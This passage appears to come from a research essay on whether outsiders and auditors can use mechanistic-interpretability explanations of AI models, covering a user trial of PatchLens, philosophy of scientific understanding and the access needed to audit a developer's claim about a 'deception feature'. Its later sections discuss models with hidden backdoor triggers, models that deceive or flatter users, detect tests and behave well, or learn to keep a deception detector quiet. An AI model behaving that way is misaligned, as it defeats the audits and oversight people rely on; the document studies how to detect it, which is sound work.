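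| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median rating of mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Complained of jargon or missing prerequisites | 10% | 45% |
| Had difficulty operating the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Had difficulty understanding what the display meant | 38% | 24% |

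PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower on the knowledge test than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 2.2 points. Transformer Explainer users were also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for this and for exposure to AI in the media left the difference about the same.

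One test question contributed a disproportionate share of the gap. In it, a user who wants a chatbot to classify a film review puts three labelled reviews in the prompt, and test-takers must choose what changes inside the model. The correct answer is that the examples become part of the input while the weights stay the same. Three of the four options mention weights, a word used in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. Without this question, the difference falls to 0.91 points out of twelve, with an interval from −2.36 to 0.54. This implies that the groups' success rates differed by about 31 percentage points on this question and by an average of less than 8 points on the others.

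Fourteen PatchLens users had written prompts containing their own worked examples in arithmetic, so they had at least seen a model continue a pattern from its input. Some PatchLens users may have understood the idea but not recognised it in the test's wording. However, the word "weights" marks a real distinction between the part of a model that training fixes and the input, which changes with every conversation. People who don't know this distinction can't say which of the two a set of examples affects. The trial can't distinguish them from people who only lacked the word.

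The difference in prompts is too large to be due to chance, but it partly reflects how the tools work. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and every unit of its tutorial suggests that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a ready-made sentence, and nine of its users never ran a prompt.

The complaints are weaker evidence, because they come from short written answers and the two researchers who classified them often disagreed until they had discussed them. The most common complaint among PatchLens users was that they didn't understand what the rows, layers, cells or values meant. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that these users had trouble with the interface rather than the material. But someone who doesn't know what a cell stands for probably hasn't understood what an activation is, so some of the trouble they attribute to the interface is trouble with the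 material.

None of the test's thirteen questions is about logit lens, patching or circuits. They cover how chatbots generate text, such as whether they look up their answers and why they can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers restricted the test to things people could learn from either tool, so a participant could get full marks without being able to interpret a patch. The tools also teach different content, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether running interventions helped anyone learn.

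Success with Transformer Explainer wouldn't show that someone was ready for circuits either. Residual connections, the additions that make up the residual stream, are central when a specialist traces a circuit, but the tool's designers treat them as a supporting detail because instructors warned that such details can overwhelm beginners.

### When plain words are enough

People can use some explanations of features without learning any of the field's terms. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied a system that searches medical texts. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 3,072 features in it, and an AI model wrote a short description of what activates each of the features they examined. For example, the AI model described one feature as reacting to texts about bone tissue, bone regeneration, bone remodelling and bone cells. Five medical experts read descriptions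 paired with passages and rated how likely each feature was to be active. Their averaged ratings were right in 27 of 30 cases.

This result is impressive because the experts needed to know medicine but not sparse autoencoders. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that had scored highest for interpretability. When an AI model made similar predictions for a wider selection of features, its answers correlated only moderately with the truth (0.44, where 1 is perfect). The experts would probably also have done worse on ordinary features, though nobody tested this.

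The task doesn't seem to require much education. For *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English each made 450 such predictions about features of a language model, and an AI judge gave the same answer as they did 97.3 per cent of the time. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), online workers only had to select the pictures that contained, for instance, a ground beetle. The researchers used the answers to calculate how well the label "ground beetle" fitted a neuron, but the workers did not need to know that neurons were involved.

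But a description of when a feature is active is only part of a circuit explanation. It leaves out which later components read the feature and what would happen if someone removed it. The medical experts could tell that a passage about bone grafts would activate the bone feature, but they did not try to predict how the search results would change without that feature.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

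Researchers outside mechanistic interpretability test directly whether people can use an explanation by asking them to predict a model's behaviour with and without it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and its output, then predict what the model will do when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation is close to de Regt's qualitative prediction test, except that it compares people's predictions with what the model actually does.

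Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with yes-or-no questions. If the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the follow-up might be whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants saw the model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the follow-up, first without the model's own explanation of its answer and then with it. The measure of usefulness is simply

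$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

The explanations helped both people and AI models make more accurate predictions on the same test. The weaker of two AI models gained about 30 percentage points. The stronger one gained about 15, because it had predicted more of the answers correctly without help. How useful an explanation seems therefore depends on what its readers already know.

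The model wrote these explanations about itself, and they may not describe how it reached its answers. An explanation that mentions a cheetah's top speed would help a reader guess what the model will say about a sports car, even if the model never used that figure. The gain therefore shows that the explanations help readers predict the model's answers, but it doesn't show that they are true.

In research on network internals, too, a pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several different rules would fit the training data perfectly. They successfully used the models' attention patterns to predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data. But ablations showed that some of these patterns suppressed the rule they predicted.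 An outsider could use such a pattern as a warning sign without understanding it, but if she removed it to stop the behaviour, she could make the behaviour worse.

Nobody seems to have run Hong and Roth's comparison with circuit explanations and people untrained in the field. Using AI models in place of the people would save money, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that the models can bypass the explanations, so their success would be weak evidence that a person could use the explanations.

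### Designing an experiment

In the philosophers' workshop, the students had little trouble asking questions or writing single prompts, but they struggled to turn a question into a series of experiments. Part of the difficulty was the programming, which PatchLens removes. The methods' requirements for prompts are harder to remove. Logit lens works best when a prompt has one predictable next token, which rules out most ordinary sentences. Patching requires two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers, each preferably a single token.

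PatchLens users coped by borrowing from the tutorial. One unit uses "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has access only to what is in the prompt. One participant replaced the colour with a kind of pet. Another applied the tutorial's false-arithmetic pattern to animals, writing that cats are made up of small mice and leaving the model to complete the sentence about dogs. Both are sensible variations that keep the form of the question and change its content. But the form came from the tutorial, so the trial doesn't show whether participants could devise one for a new question.

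People can learn this skill outside the field. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning researchers and engineers a tool for steering, which means making a feature stronger or weaker to see how the output changes. Seven had never used steering. All eight had to correct two kinds of error in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, writing in a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made the model predict a lower-status job.

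All eight participants corrected both kinds of error, and six stated a hypothesis about the cause before they intervened. But only one understood that the tool's slider multiplied a feature's activation by a number between 0 and 2. Four thought they were adjusting the model's weights, and another thought they were fine-tuning it (training it further). Participants could run a useful experiment despite misunderstanding the intervention, but the misunderstanding would matter as soon as they had to say what the experiment had established. Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that the errors were easy to guess from the pictures. One participant fixed the first error by trial and error without working out what was wrong.

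Knowing the vocabulary doesn't guarantee success. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) tested a feature-exploration tool with five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability and already knew about sparse autoencoders. The tool showed each feature with short snippets of the news articles that activated it. Some snippets were too short for the students to work out what the feature represented. Pasting in a snippet didn't always reproduce the activation, because words elsewhere in the article had influenced the original. Some students began to doubt the quality of the features. More context would have helped with the snippets, but the students also had to decide whether a puzzling result was due to the model, the autoencoder or the tool.

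An AI agent might run the experiments and write the explanation for someone without training in the field, but that person would still have to decide whether to believe it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents form hypotheses about the parts of 84 small, partly artificial circuits and test those hypotheses with interventions. The agents produced useful explanations, but Khan and colleagues regard reliable validation as the main remaining obstacle.

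### Knowing how far a result reaches

Plain labels and tools like PatchLens can let an outsider use circuit explanations without programming or learning much of the vocabulary, but they don't show the limits of a result. A user who changes a model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris" with one patch may not realise that this is weak evidence, or that a different layer might matter for a question about the Taj Mahal.

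A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret. A specialist would try another position, but a beginner could just as easily conclude that the prompt was badly chosen or the tool was broken. In the PatchLens pilot, two participants lost confidence in the tool after prompts ending in a space gave misleading results. The tool was at fault because it failed to remove the space, which changes the tokens the model receives. A user would need some knowledge of tokens to diagnose that.

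Users may not notice gaps in their understanding. In the trial, participants rated how well they could explain each of nine topics. PatchLens users rated themselves slightly higher on average than Transformer Explainer users, although they had answered fewer questions correctly. Their ratings were higher than their test results on six topics, compared with one topic for the other group. This comparison is only suggestive, because it treats a five-point rating as a percentage and many participants gave every topic the same rating. But it fits Keil's finding that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices.

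Technical training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Five of Labarta and colleagues' eight participants pointed out limits to their own causal conclusions without being asked, and three said that correcting individual predictions doesn't show that a fix will generalise. But Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which machine learning practitioners trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and applied it beyond what the methods support.

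Outsiders can't rely on an interpretability score either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several standard measures of how interpretable image models' features are. One of their measures, which they checked in a user study, depends on how well an AI model can predict a feature's activations from a description of the feature. The established measures did not correlate with it or with one another. A developer could therefore truthfully report a high score on one measure for features that do badly on another, and only a reader who knew the measures could see the problem.

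General warnings may not be enough to teach people these limits. The closest evidence is mixed, and it concerns chatbots, not circuits. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru found in 2025 that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not make people less likely to accept its incorrect recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. In a 2026 study by O. Clerc and colleagues, however, a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses. The length of the teaching, its content or the people taught could explain the difference. Neither study tested whether participants could tell a well-supported claim about a model's internals from a poorly supported one.

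## Is an explanation that only specialists can use enough for everyone else?

Suppose a developer can explain correctly, in terms of circuits, why its model did something harmful. Most of the people who decide whether the model stays in use could do nothing with the explanation. De Regt's theory seems to imply that it is therefore worthless to them, by an argument like this:

1. To understand why a model did something, a person needs an explanation that is intelligible to that person.
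2. Whether an explanation is intelligible depends on the skills of the people who use it.
3. Few people have the skills that explanations of circuits require.
4. Explanations of circuits therefore give understanding only to those few.
5. To audit a model, an auditor has to understand why it does what it does.
6. Explanations of circuits therefore cannot support an audit by outsiders.

De Regt does not draw this conclusion, since he writes about scientists and hardly discusses the people who rely on them. The fifth step is the weakest, because people constantly rely on things that only other people understand. Some of the earlier steps also need qualifying in ways that affect what an auditor could learn from a circuit.

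### A student and a regulator

De Regt's example in *Can scientific understanding be reduced to knowledge?* (2022) supports the first step. A student who says that global warming happens because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has increased knows the cause, but in de Regt's view she does not yet understand why the warming happens. For that she has to grasp how the cause produces the effect, which takes a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

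With such a model she could reason that sunlight mostly passes through carbon dioxide and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation, and that carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation and sends part of it back down. She could then explain why the same amount of argon, which does not absorb infrared, would not warm the planet in this way, something she couldn't learn from the sentence about carbon dioxide.

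A regulator could be given a correct explanation and still not know how to act on it. Suppose a bank puts several customers' records into its chatbot's prompt, and the chatbot reveals one customer's account number to another. The developer tells the regulator that an induction circuit produced the number. If the developer is right, the regulator knows the cause, but he still has to decide whether the bank may switch the chatbot back on. A specialist could tell him that an induction circuit copies from the prompt, so taking the records out of the prompt would stop this kind of leak. She would also warn him that disabling one induction head might not stop it, because other heads can often do the same copying, and that the model could still produce the number without copying it from the prompt if it had memorised it in training.

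The regulator is worse off than the student. The student can fill the gap from any textbook, whose contents many independent groups of scientists have checked. The regulator is asking about one output of one model, which perhaps nobody outside the company has studied. If he has no reason to trust the developer, it is doubtful whether he even knows what caused the output.

In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues measured something like the student's gap. Páez reports in *Axe the X in XAI* (the X stands for "explainable") that they tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and whether they could predict its advice in new situations. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice. Examples of how the advice would have changed in a different situation helped with neither. The experiment didn't involve circuits, but it shows that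 people can learn to name a cause without getting better at prediction.

### Using an explanation and finding one

The argument is that few people can understand anything by means of circuits because few can analyse them. A story in Sullivan's *Understanding* (2017), told for a different purpose, suggests that this inference is too quick.

A man comes home to find his house on fire. The fire marshal tells him that a box of old nine-volt batteries sparked and caught fire, that such batteries often cause fires, and that he should put tape over the tops of any he keeps. The man remembers touching one with his tongue as a child and feeling a jolt, and he understands how the fire started. He tells his young daughter that the house burned down "because old batteries caught fire". She knows the cause but, like the climate student, doesn't understand how it started the fire.

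The father has no training in fire investigation and could never have found the cause in the ashes, but after a short conversation he can prevent the next fire. Using the explanation took much less skill than finding it. This is compatible with de Regt's claim that intelligibility depends on skills, but it means that the number of people who can trace a circuit is a poor estimate of the number who can use the results.

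The marshal's explanation helped because he could connect it to something the homeowner already knew. Some findings about circuits can be explained this way. "The chatbot copied the number from the records in its prompt" uses no technical vocabulary and suggests a sensible precaution. But it leaves out how the developer knows this and whether anything else in the model could do the copying. The homeowner has no reason to doubt the marshal, who did not sell him the batteries, but an auditor has to examine what the explanation leaves out because the developer might be wrong or have something to hide.

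Sullivan argues that understanding is not know-how. She accepts that people who understand something have certain abilities, and she adopts a demanding list of them from the philosopher Alison Hills: following an explanation, putting it in their own words, inferring the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and making the same inferences in similar cases. But she thinks these are abilities to comprehend and to judge, the kind people also use when they learn ordinary facts. They are not practical abilities like centring clay on a potter's wheel, which nobody learns just by watching videos. Someone can understand why the clay has to be in the centre without being able to put it there, or why one step of a proof follows from another without being able to complete the proof.

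If she is right, an auditor could understand why a patching experiment supports a claim without being able to run one. This view is more hopeful for auditors than a strict reading of de Regt, who emphasises the skill of building models. But it does not help the regulator. If the chatbot prints an account number next week that is nowhere in its prompt, he ought to see that copying from the prompt cannot explain it, but he doesn't. Whether philosophers classify what he lacks as know-how makes little difference to the bank's customers.

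The classification affects how much a written report could help the regulator. Some philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, hold that the father understands better than his daughter simply because he knows more facts about the fire. On that view, a developer could help the regulator by attaching answers to fifty questions about what would happen if things were different. This would prepare him well for those fifty cases and close variants. For any other case, he would have to judge which of the fifty it resembled, and de Regt doubts that written rules can fully replace practice in making such judgements. Nobody seems to have tried this with circuits, so it is unclear how much a good set of answers would help.

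The third step, that few people have the skills, is therefore plausible for full explanations of circuits but much less plausible for plain statements of what a circuit does. It is also true only for now, because people can learn these skills and better tools may reduce how much they have to learn.

### Different users, different needs

Páez thinks philosophers should stop trying to define an explanation of an AI system and instead ask whether people understand the system, which for him means that they can use it successfully. Success could mean predicting the system, fixing it, profiting from it or gaming it, so no single standard fits everyone. A doctor and an engineer may both understand the same system even though neither could do what the other does with it.

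For many users Páez recommends surrogate models. A surrogate is a simple model *M* that gives nearly the same outputs as the complicated model *f*:

$$M(x) \approx f(x)$$

The surrogate *M* might be a short list of if-then rules. One of Páez's examples is a set of rules for predicting strokes that is about as simple as the scoring systems doctors already use and performed about as well as some much more complicated models. A surrogate is never strictly true of its target, but Páez calls it "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

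Whether a surrogate is true enough depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a surrogate matches the bank's chatbot in 9,999 conversations out of 10,000, but misses the one in which the chatbot leaks an account number. That may be accurate enough for someone who uses the chatbot every day, but it is useless to the regulator, who is looking for rare failures. A surrogate would have failed in the same way on Hubinger's models with the hidden 2024 trigger if nobody had included that year in the comparison.

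Páez turns to surrogate models partly because he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network's output. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify the parameters in its hidden layers, but anyone with white-box access can read every parameter. His other reason is that the parameters are very hard to relate to the input. This is a real difficulty, and circuit research tries to overcome it.

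Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that different users need different aids, but they think such aids are not enough on their own. They argue that somebody has to understand how an AI system functions as a whole if it is to be safe, as society wants. In their example, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label saying "phone" on it. A method that highlights influential parts of the picture would point to the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it, which made the error easy to explain and predict. An airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness.

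Kästner and Crook also cite the European Union's AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk systems should "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". They think this requires understanding in detail how the system functions. The wording may require less, since a driver can know a car's capacities and limitations without knowing much about its engine. But drivers can rely on a long history of similar cars in similar conditions. The more an AI system's future inputs differ from those people have tested, the stronger the case for examining its internal workings.

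This kind of research takes technical knowledge, money and time, so Kästner and Crook expect experts to be the ones who understand the systems. They observe that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. On their view, the fifth step is false, because the few who understand a system can make it safe for everyone else. But laypeople's belief may be mistaken, and Kästner and Crook do not say how a layperson could find out. Their main example of success also covers the first five layers of one image-recognition network, which is far less than a whole chatbot.

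*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) emphasises how people come to have their abilities. On Stuart's account, someone pragmatically understands a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her purposes, and deserves credit for having gained them. Skills differ from mere abilities in that people learn them and have some control over using them. For example, anyone with good eyesight can see an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned to see the tumour in it.

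This distinction helps in thinking about auditors who use software or AI agents to examine a model. A tool may help an auditor produce correct answers, but if he can't tell when its answers are wrong, he has gained little skill and will accept its mistakes on the first model it handles badly. Stuart proposes that one skill is better than another if it holds up better when circumstances change. An auditor's employer could test this by giving him an unfamiliar model.

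Whether people deserve credit for their skills matters less for audits. Someone with an inborn knack for spotting bad claims about circuits would audit just as accurately as someone who had learned to spot them. A stricter version of the account, which Stuart describes without endorsing, says that people must also correctly recognise that they have the skills. Audits need something close to this, because an auditor who misjudges her own skills may certify things she can't assess. The PatchLens trial suggests that people easily make this mistake about their skills.

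### The charge of relativism

If understanding depends on a community's skills, it can seem that any community could declare that it understands something. Astrologers find astrology intelligible and can see what it implies for someone born in August without calculating anything. Circuit researchers might likewise feel that they understand a network because they have become comfortable with a vocabulary.

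Groups differ in their skills, but whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on who makes it. Astrologers pass de Regt's test of intelligibility but fail his requirement of empirical adequacy. A specialist may need years of training to predict that disabling certain attention heads will stop a model from copying random tokens but not from translating. Once she disables them, even a reader who has never heard of attention heads can see whether the model still copies the tokens. Ylikoski similarly argues that we judge a person's understanding by whether she performs correctly, regardless of what goes on in her head.

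Páez notes that many claims about what would have happened are impossible to verify. Climate scientists, for example, cannot rerun the twentieth century without the emissions. Researchers who study neural networks are in a much better position because they can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without a particular attention head. Kästner and Crook count this as one reason to expect more progress on AI systems than on the brain. Being able to run such tests also makes relativism less of a threat to circuit research than to most sciences, at least where someone outside the community has access to the weights.

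Whether an explanation passes still depends partly on the specialist community, which usually decides which predictions to test and how closely the results must match. For example, removing any one of a great many attention heads is likely to make the model worse, so correctly predicting this for one head is weak evidence for the theory behind the prediction. An outsider can guard against this without technical knowledge by asking who chose the prediction and whether someone with a different account of the model would have predicted something else.

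### Relying on people who understand

The fifth step assumes that an auditor has to understand a model personally. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that knowledge doesn't work this way in a specialised world, where people depend on experts for much of what they know. Goldman (2001) writes in *Experts* that Hardwig thinks a layperson can get knowledge from experts even though this reliance is necessarily blind.

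Goldman finds that too pessimistic, because a novice can often gather evidence about the expert. He imagines someone sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed, listening to a bystander describe the passing traffic. Believing the descriptions seems reasonable until she opens her eyes and sees that the bystander is wearing a blindfold. The regulator can likewise check what the specialist was able to observe, by asking whether she had access to the model's weights, whether she could run experiments of her own choosing, and how much time she had. The researchers who investigated the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face could not query the main model involved, and nobody needs to know what a residual stream is to see that this limited what they could find out.

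The problem is harder when two specialists disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between two responses, assessing the issue oneself and assessing the experts' reliability. The first is unpromising for a novice, who lacks the experts' training. But he can't directly observe who is reliable either, and mostly sees reputation instead. For Goldman, an expert is someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and can use it to answer new questions, whether or not she has a reputation for it.

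A non-specialist could count how many experts are on each side. Goldman objects that a further expert's agreement adds nothing unless it is at least partly independent of the others'. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general. Either way, independence is a practical concern in a field as small as circuit research, where people often share mentors, software and reading lists, so specialists who agree may have made the same mistake for the same reason.

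Goldman considers an expert's track record the most promising evidence of expertise for a novice. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks when a novice can judge that record. A car owner can see that the mechanic got the car started. She can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely fall out of the sky, so she has reason to trust the profession and therefore its licences. Nguyen calls such fields obvious. In subtle fields, such as number theory, novices cannot tell good work from bad. Even then, they may be able to judge a field indirectly, through another field that relies on it. Hardly anyone can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see whether a reactor works.

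Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it is subtle and has no link to an obvious one, so that only an expert can recognise another expert. He thinks morality and art are likely examples. Circuit research isn't an island, because anyone can see some of its results. If a specialist says she can make a model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome" by changing one activation, a regulator can watch her do it. But he would find it much harder to tell whether she has found the whole mechanism, or whether another specialist would have found a different one. Circuit research at present seems to be what Nguyen suggests calling a "cognitive swamp", a field where tests and links exist but are obscure, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

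People with some training are better placed to recognise expertise. Nguyen describes having an adviser who keeps producing arguments that he could not have come up with himself but recognises, on reflection, as better than his own. He can therefore tell that the adviser is more expert than he is. An auditor who has traced a few simple circuits might recognise a better specialist in the same way. But partial experts also choose badly. An auditor with a wrong idea about how circuits work will tend to trust specialists who share it, and they will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap honest, careful people.

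The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe another kind of partial expert. In work published from 2002 onwards, they distinguish people who can contribute to a field from people who can only converse in it, and they call the second group's skill interactional expertise. Collins had spent many years among physicists who study gravitational waves without doing any of their physics. In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

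Collins could apparently reason about the physics without doing the calculations, which is close to what de Regt's test requires. An auditor with the same fluency in circuits could ask good questions and notice evasive answers. But fluency takes years of contact with a community, and people absorb its assumptions along the way. The test Collins took compared written answers, so it did not show that he could have spotted a faulty experiment. The judges were also specialists, and a regulator without their expertise who wanted to hire someone like Collins would have trouble telling him from a confident bluffer.

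### Outcomes that outsiders can check

In medicine, outsiders can check whether a drug works without understanding how it works. Few patients could follow an account of how a drug lowers blood pressure. But researchers can give the drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group and count the strokes in each half, and most people can understand the count. The group needs to be large because many patients get better without the drug, so a single recovery proves little.

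Such counts also protect patients when their doctors' explanations are wrong. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die if their hearts often produced extra beats. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so prescribing them made sense. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo and published its results in 1991. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The doctors knew far more about the heart than their patients did, but they had still reasoned their way to a treatment that killed people.

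Some claims about circuits have outcomes of this kind. If the developer of the bank's chatbot reports that it has disabled the circuit behind the leak, testers who know nothing about circuits can try to make the chatbot leak again. Suppose they make 1,000 attempts that resemble real conversations, and every attempt fails. If *p* is the chance of a leak in one conversation, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the chatbot leaks in fewer than three conversations in a thousand. If it has 100,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 leaks a day.

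The test would have had the same result if the developer had left the circuit alone and added a filter that blocks account numbers. It shows how well the repair works but provides almost no evidence about whether the explanation is true. Patients are usually in the same position, and it rarely troubles them because their goal is to get better.

An auditor may need to do more than check the outcomes of specialists' claims about circuits, because the main reason to look inside a model is that tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose a developer says that its specialists have examined the model's circuits and found no hidden trigger. The model will behave normally if they are right, but also if there is a trigger that nobody has set off yet. Outsiders therefore find it hardest to check circuit claims by their outcomes when ordinary testing is least adequate, which is also when the claims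 would be most valuable.

If specialists' explanations prove correct in cases where the truth becomes known, outsiders could still trust their explanations in other cases. We do something similar when we board a new type of aircraft. But the next flight closely resembles millions of earlier ones, whereas a specialist's successes on small, well-studied networks may be weak evidence of how well she will explain a large, unfamiliar one.

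None of this requires the auditor to understand the model personally. A more defensible version of the fifth step requires someone independent of the developer to understand the explanation, and the auditor to have evidence that this person does. The argument then allows audits by outsiders, but excludes any audit based on a circuit explanation that only the developer's staff can use.

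## What does an external auditor need in order to check a claim about circuits?

Suppose a developer tells an auditor, "This feature tracks deception and was inactive in our tests." The developer hopes the auditor will conclude that the model didn't deceive anyone in the tests and is unlikely to do so after release. To check the claim, the auditor needs access to the model's internals, the skill to redo the analysis, and enough independence to report a result the developer dislikes.

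Checking a claim about circuits takes access to the model, skill, and independence, and having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A company's own interpretability team has access and skill, but it isn't independent because the company pays its salaries. A university researcher may have skill and independence but no access to the model.

### Redoing the analysis

The developer probably found the feature with a sparse autoencoder. For an activation *x*, the autoencoder computes how active feature *i* is:

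$$a_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

It then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions $d_i$, with something left over:

$$x = c + \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

The autoencoder learns $w_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and the constant vector *c*, which together make up the feature dictionary. The remainder, *e*(*x*), is what the dictionary does not capture. "Inactive in our tests" means $a_i(x)$ was zero, or below some threshold, at every token the developer examined.

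| Step | Access | Skill | What the auditor still accepts from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain activations | Reading activations at one layer | Programming, and knowing which layer and tokens matter | That this is the model the developer tested and will release |
| Obtain or retrain the dictionary | A copy of the dictionary, or activations from a very large amount of text | Training autoencoders and judging their quality | If she uses a copy, that the developer didn't choose it because its deception feature was quiet |
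| Check the label | Running her own prompts and reading the feature | Telling deception from things that resemble it | Very little, if she collects the examples herself |
| Intervene | Altering activations | Designing ablations and recognising side effects | That the developer's interface makes the changes she requests |
| Choose fresh prompts | Running her own prompts and reading the feature | Knowing how deception could arise where people will use the model | That training didn't teach the model to keep the feature quiet |

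Specialists disagree about how much access the early steps require. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability among the techniques that need white-box access or its remote equivalent. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, think evaluators could use sparse autoencoders and steering with information about individual layers, a form of grey-box access. This access would be enough to read one feature, but not to trace the circuit that activates it.

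A developer worried about its secrets might share only the feature's value at each token, which is one number instead of several thousand. The auditor could then confirm that the feature was inactive but couldn't examine the dictionary or look for signs of deception elsewhere in the activation. Casper and colleagues describe a better compromise, in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model that they can inspect freely and then submit those tests to be run on the real one. This works better for a fixed list of tests than for an investigation in which the auditor chooses each experiment based on the last result.

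Retraining the dictionary takes the most computation of any step. With a million features and activations of 10,000 numbers each, a dictionary contains about 20 billion numbers. Even then, a new dictionary might not settle whether the developer's claim is true. The auditor's version might reconstruct the activations just as well but split deception into separate features for bluffing in games, hiding mistakes and flattering the user, or contain nothing she would call deception. In that case, the claim would depend on the developer's choice of dictionary as well as on the model.

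The auditor can run a less demanding check on the developer's dictionary. She replaces each activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, which leaves out the reconstruction error *e*(*x*), and measures how much worse the model does on its usual tasks. If it does much worse, the model relies on information that the dictionary misses, some of which could concern deception.

### Does the feature track deception?

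If a developer claims that a feature detects deception, the label is probably the part most likely to be wrong. The developer may have chosen the word "deception" because the feature was active on stories about con men. But a model can represent deception in a text it is reading without deceiving anyone, and it might deceive a user without activating the feature. Somebody will notice the false alarms if the feature is active too often, but missed deception is easier to overlook because the developer sees no alarm and was hoping for none.

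The auditor therefore needs cases in which she knows that the model is deceiving someone. She can easily get it to play a liar, but role-play may involve different features from unprompted deception. Suppose she finds 100 suitable replies and the feature is active in 60 of them. If the feature misses deception at random, and the model had deceived people five times in the developer's tests, the probability that the feature would have been inactive all five times is $0.4^5$, or about 1 per cent. But if the 40 replies it missed all involve the model concealing its own mistakes, the feature could be inactive in any number of such cases. The auditor therefore also has to judge what the misses have in common, which she can't do by arithmetic alone.

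Interpretability can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. Casper and colleagues discuss a sycophantic model that tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If no classifier could identify from the model's activations which kind of user it was talking to, the model would lack the information it needs to pander. An inactive deception feature doesn't rule out deception, because the rest of the activation may still contain the relevant information. Even in the sycophancy example, an auditor could show only that the classifiers she tried had failed.

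Interventions can show how strongly an inactive feature indicates that the model isn't deceiving. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so the auditor has to run this test on the deceptive replies she collected when checking the feature's label. If the model stops deceiving when she removes the feature, it depended on the feature in those cases. If it still deceives, it can do so without the feature, and the developer's clean test results are much weaker evidence. She also has to check that the model didn't stop deceiving only because the ablation made it incoherent, for instance by removing other features of similar strength and comparing the replies.

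Writing fresh prompts takes less specialised skill. A bank's fraud investigators may know better than any interpretability researcher how a customer-service model could mislead people. But it is hard to write prompts that the model doesn't detect as tests. If the model behaves well because it detects a test, the deception feature will correctly be inactive, and the auditor will learn nothing about how the model will behave after release.

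The auditor cannot find out by prompting the model whether training rewarded it for keeping this feature's activation low. If training did, the model may have learned to deceive in ways that the feature does not detect. To check, she would need training records, which are part of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

### Levels of access

The current case for white-box audits comes largely from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. They argued that black-box tests can reveal a failure by eliciting it, but that an auditor who understands a model's computations can also find evidence that a kind of failure is absent. As far as is publicly known, external audits of leading models at the time had been black-box, with limited supporting documents. Casper and colleagues called deeper access "necessary but not sufficient", though their main further concern was the incentives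 of developers and auditors rather than auditors' skills.

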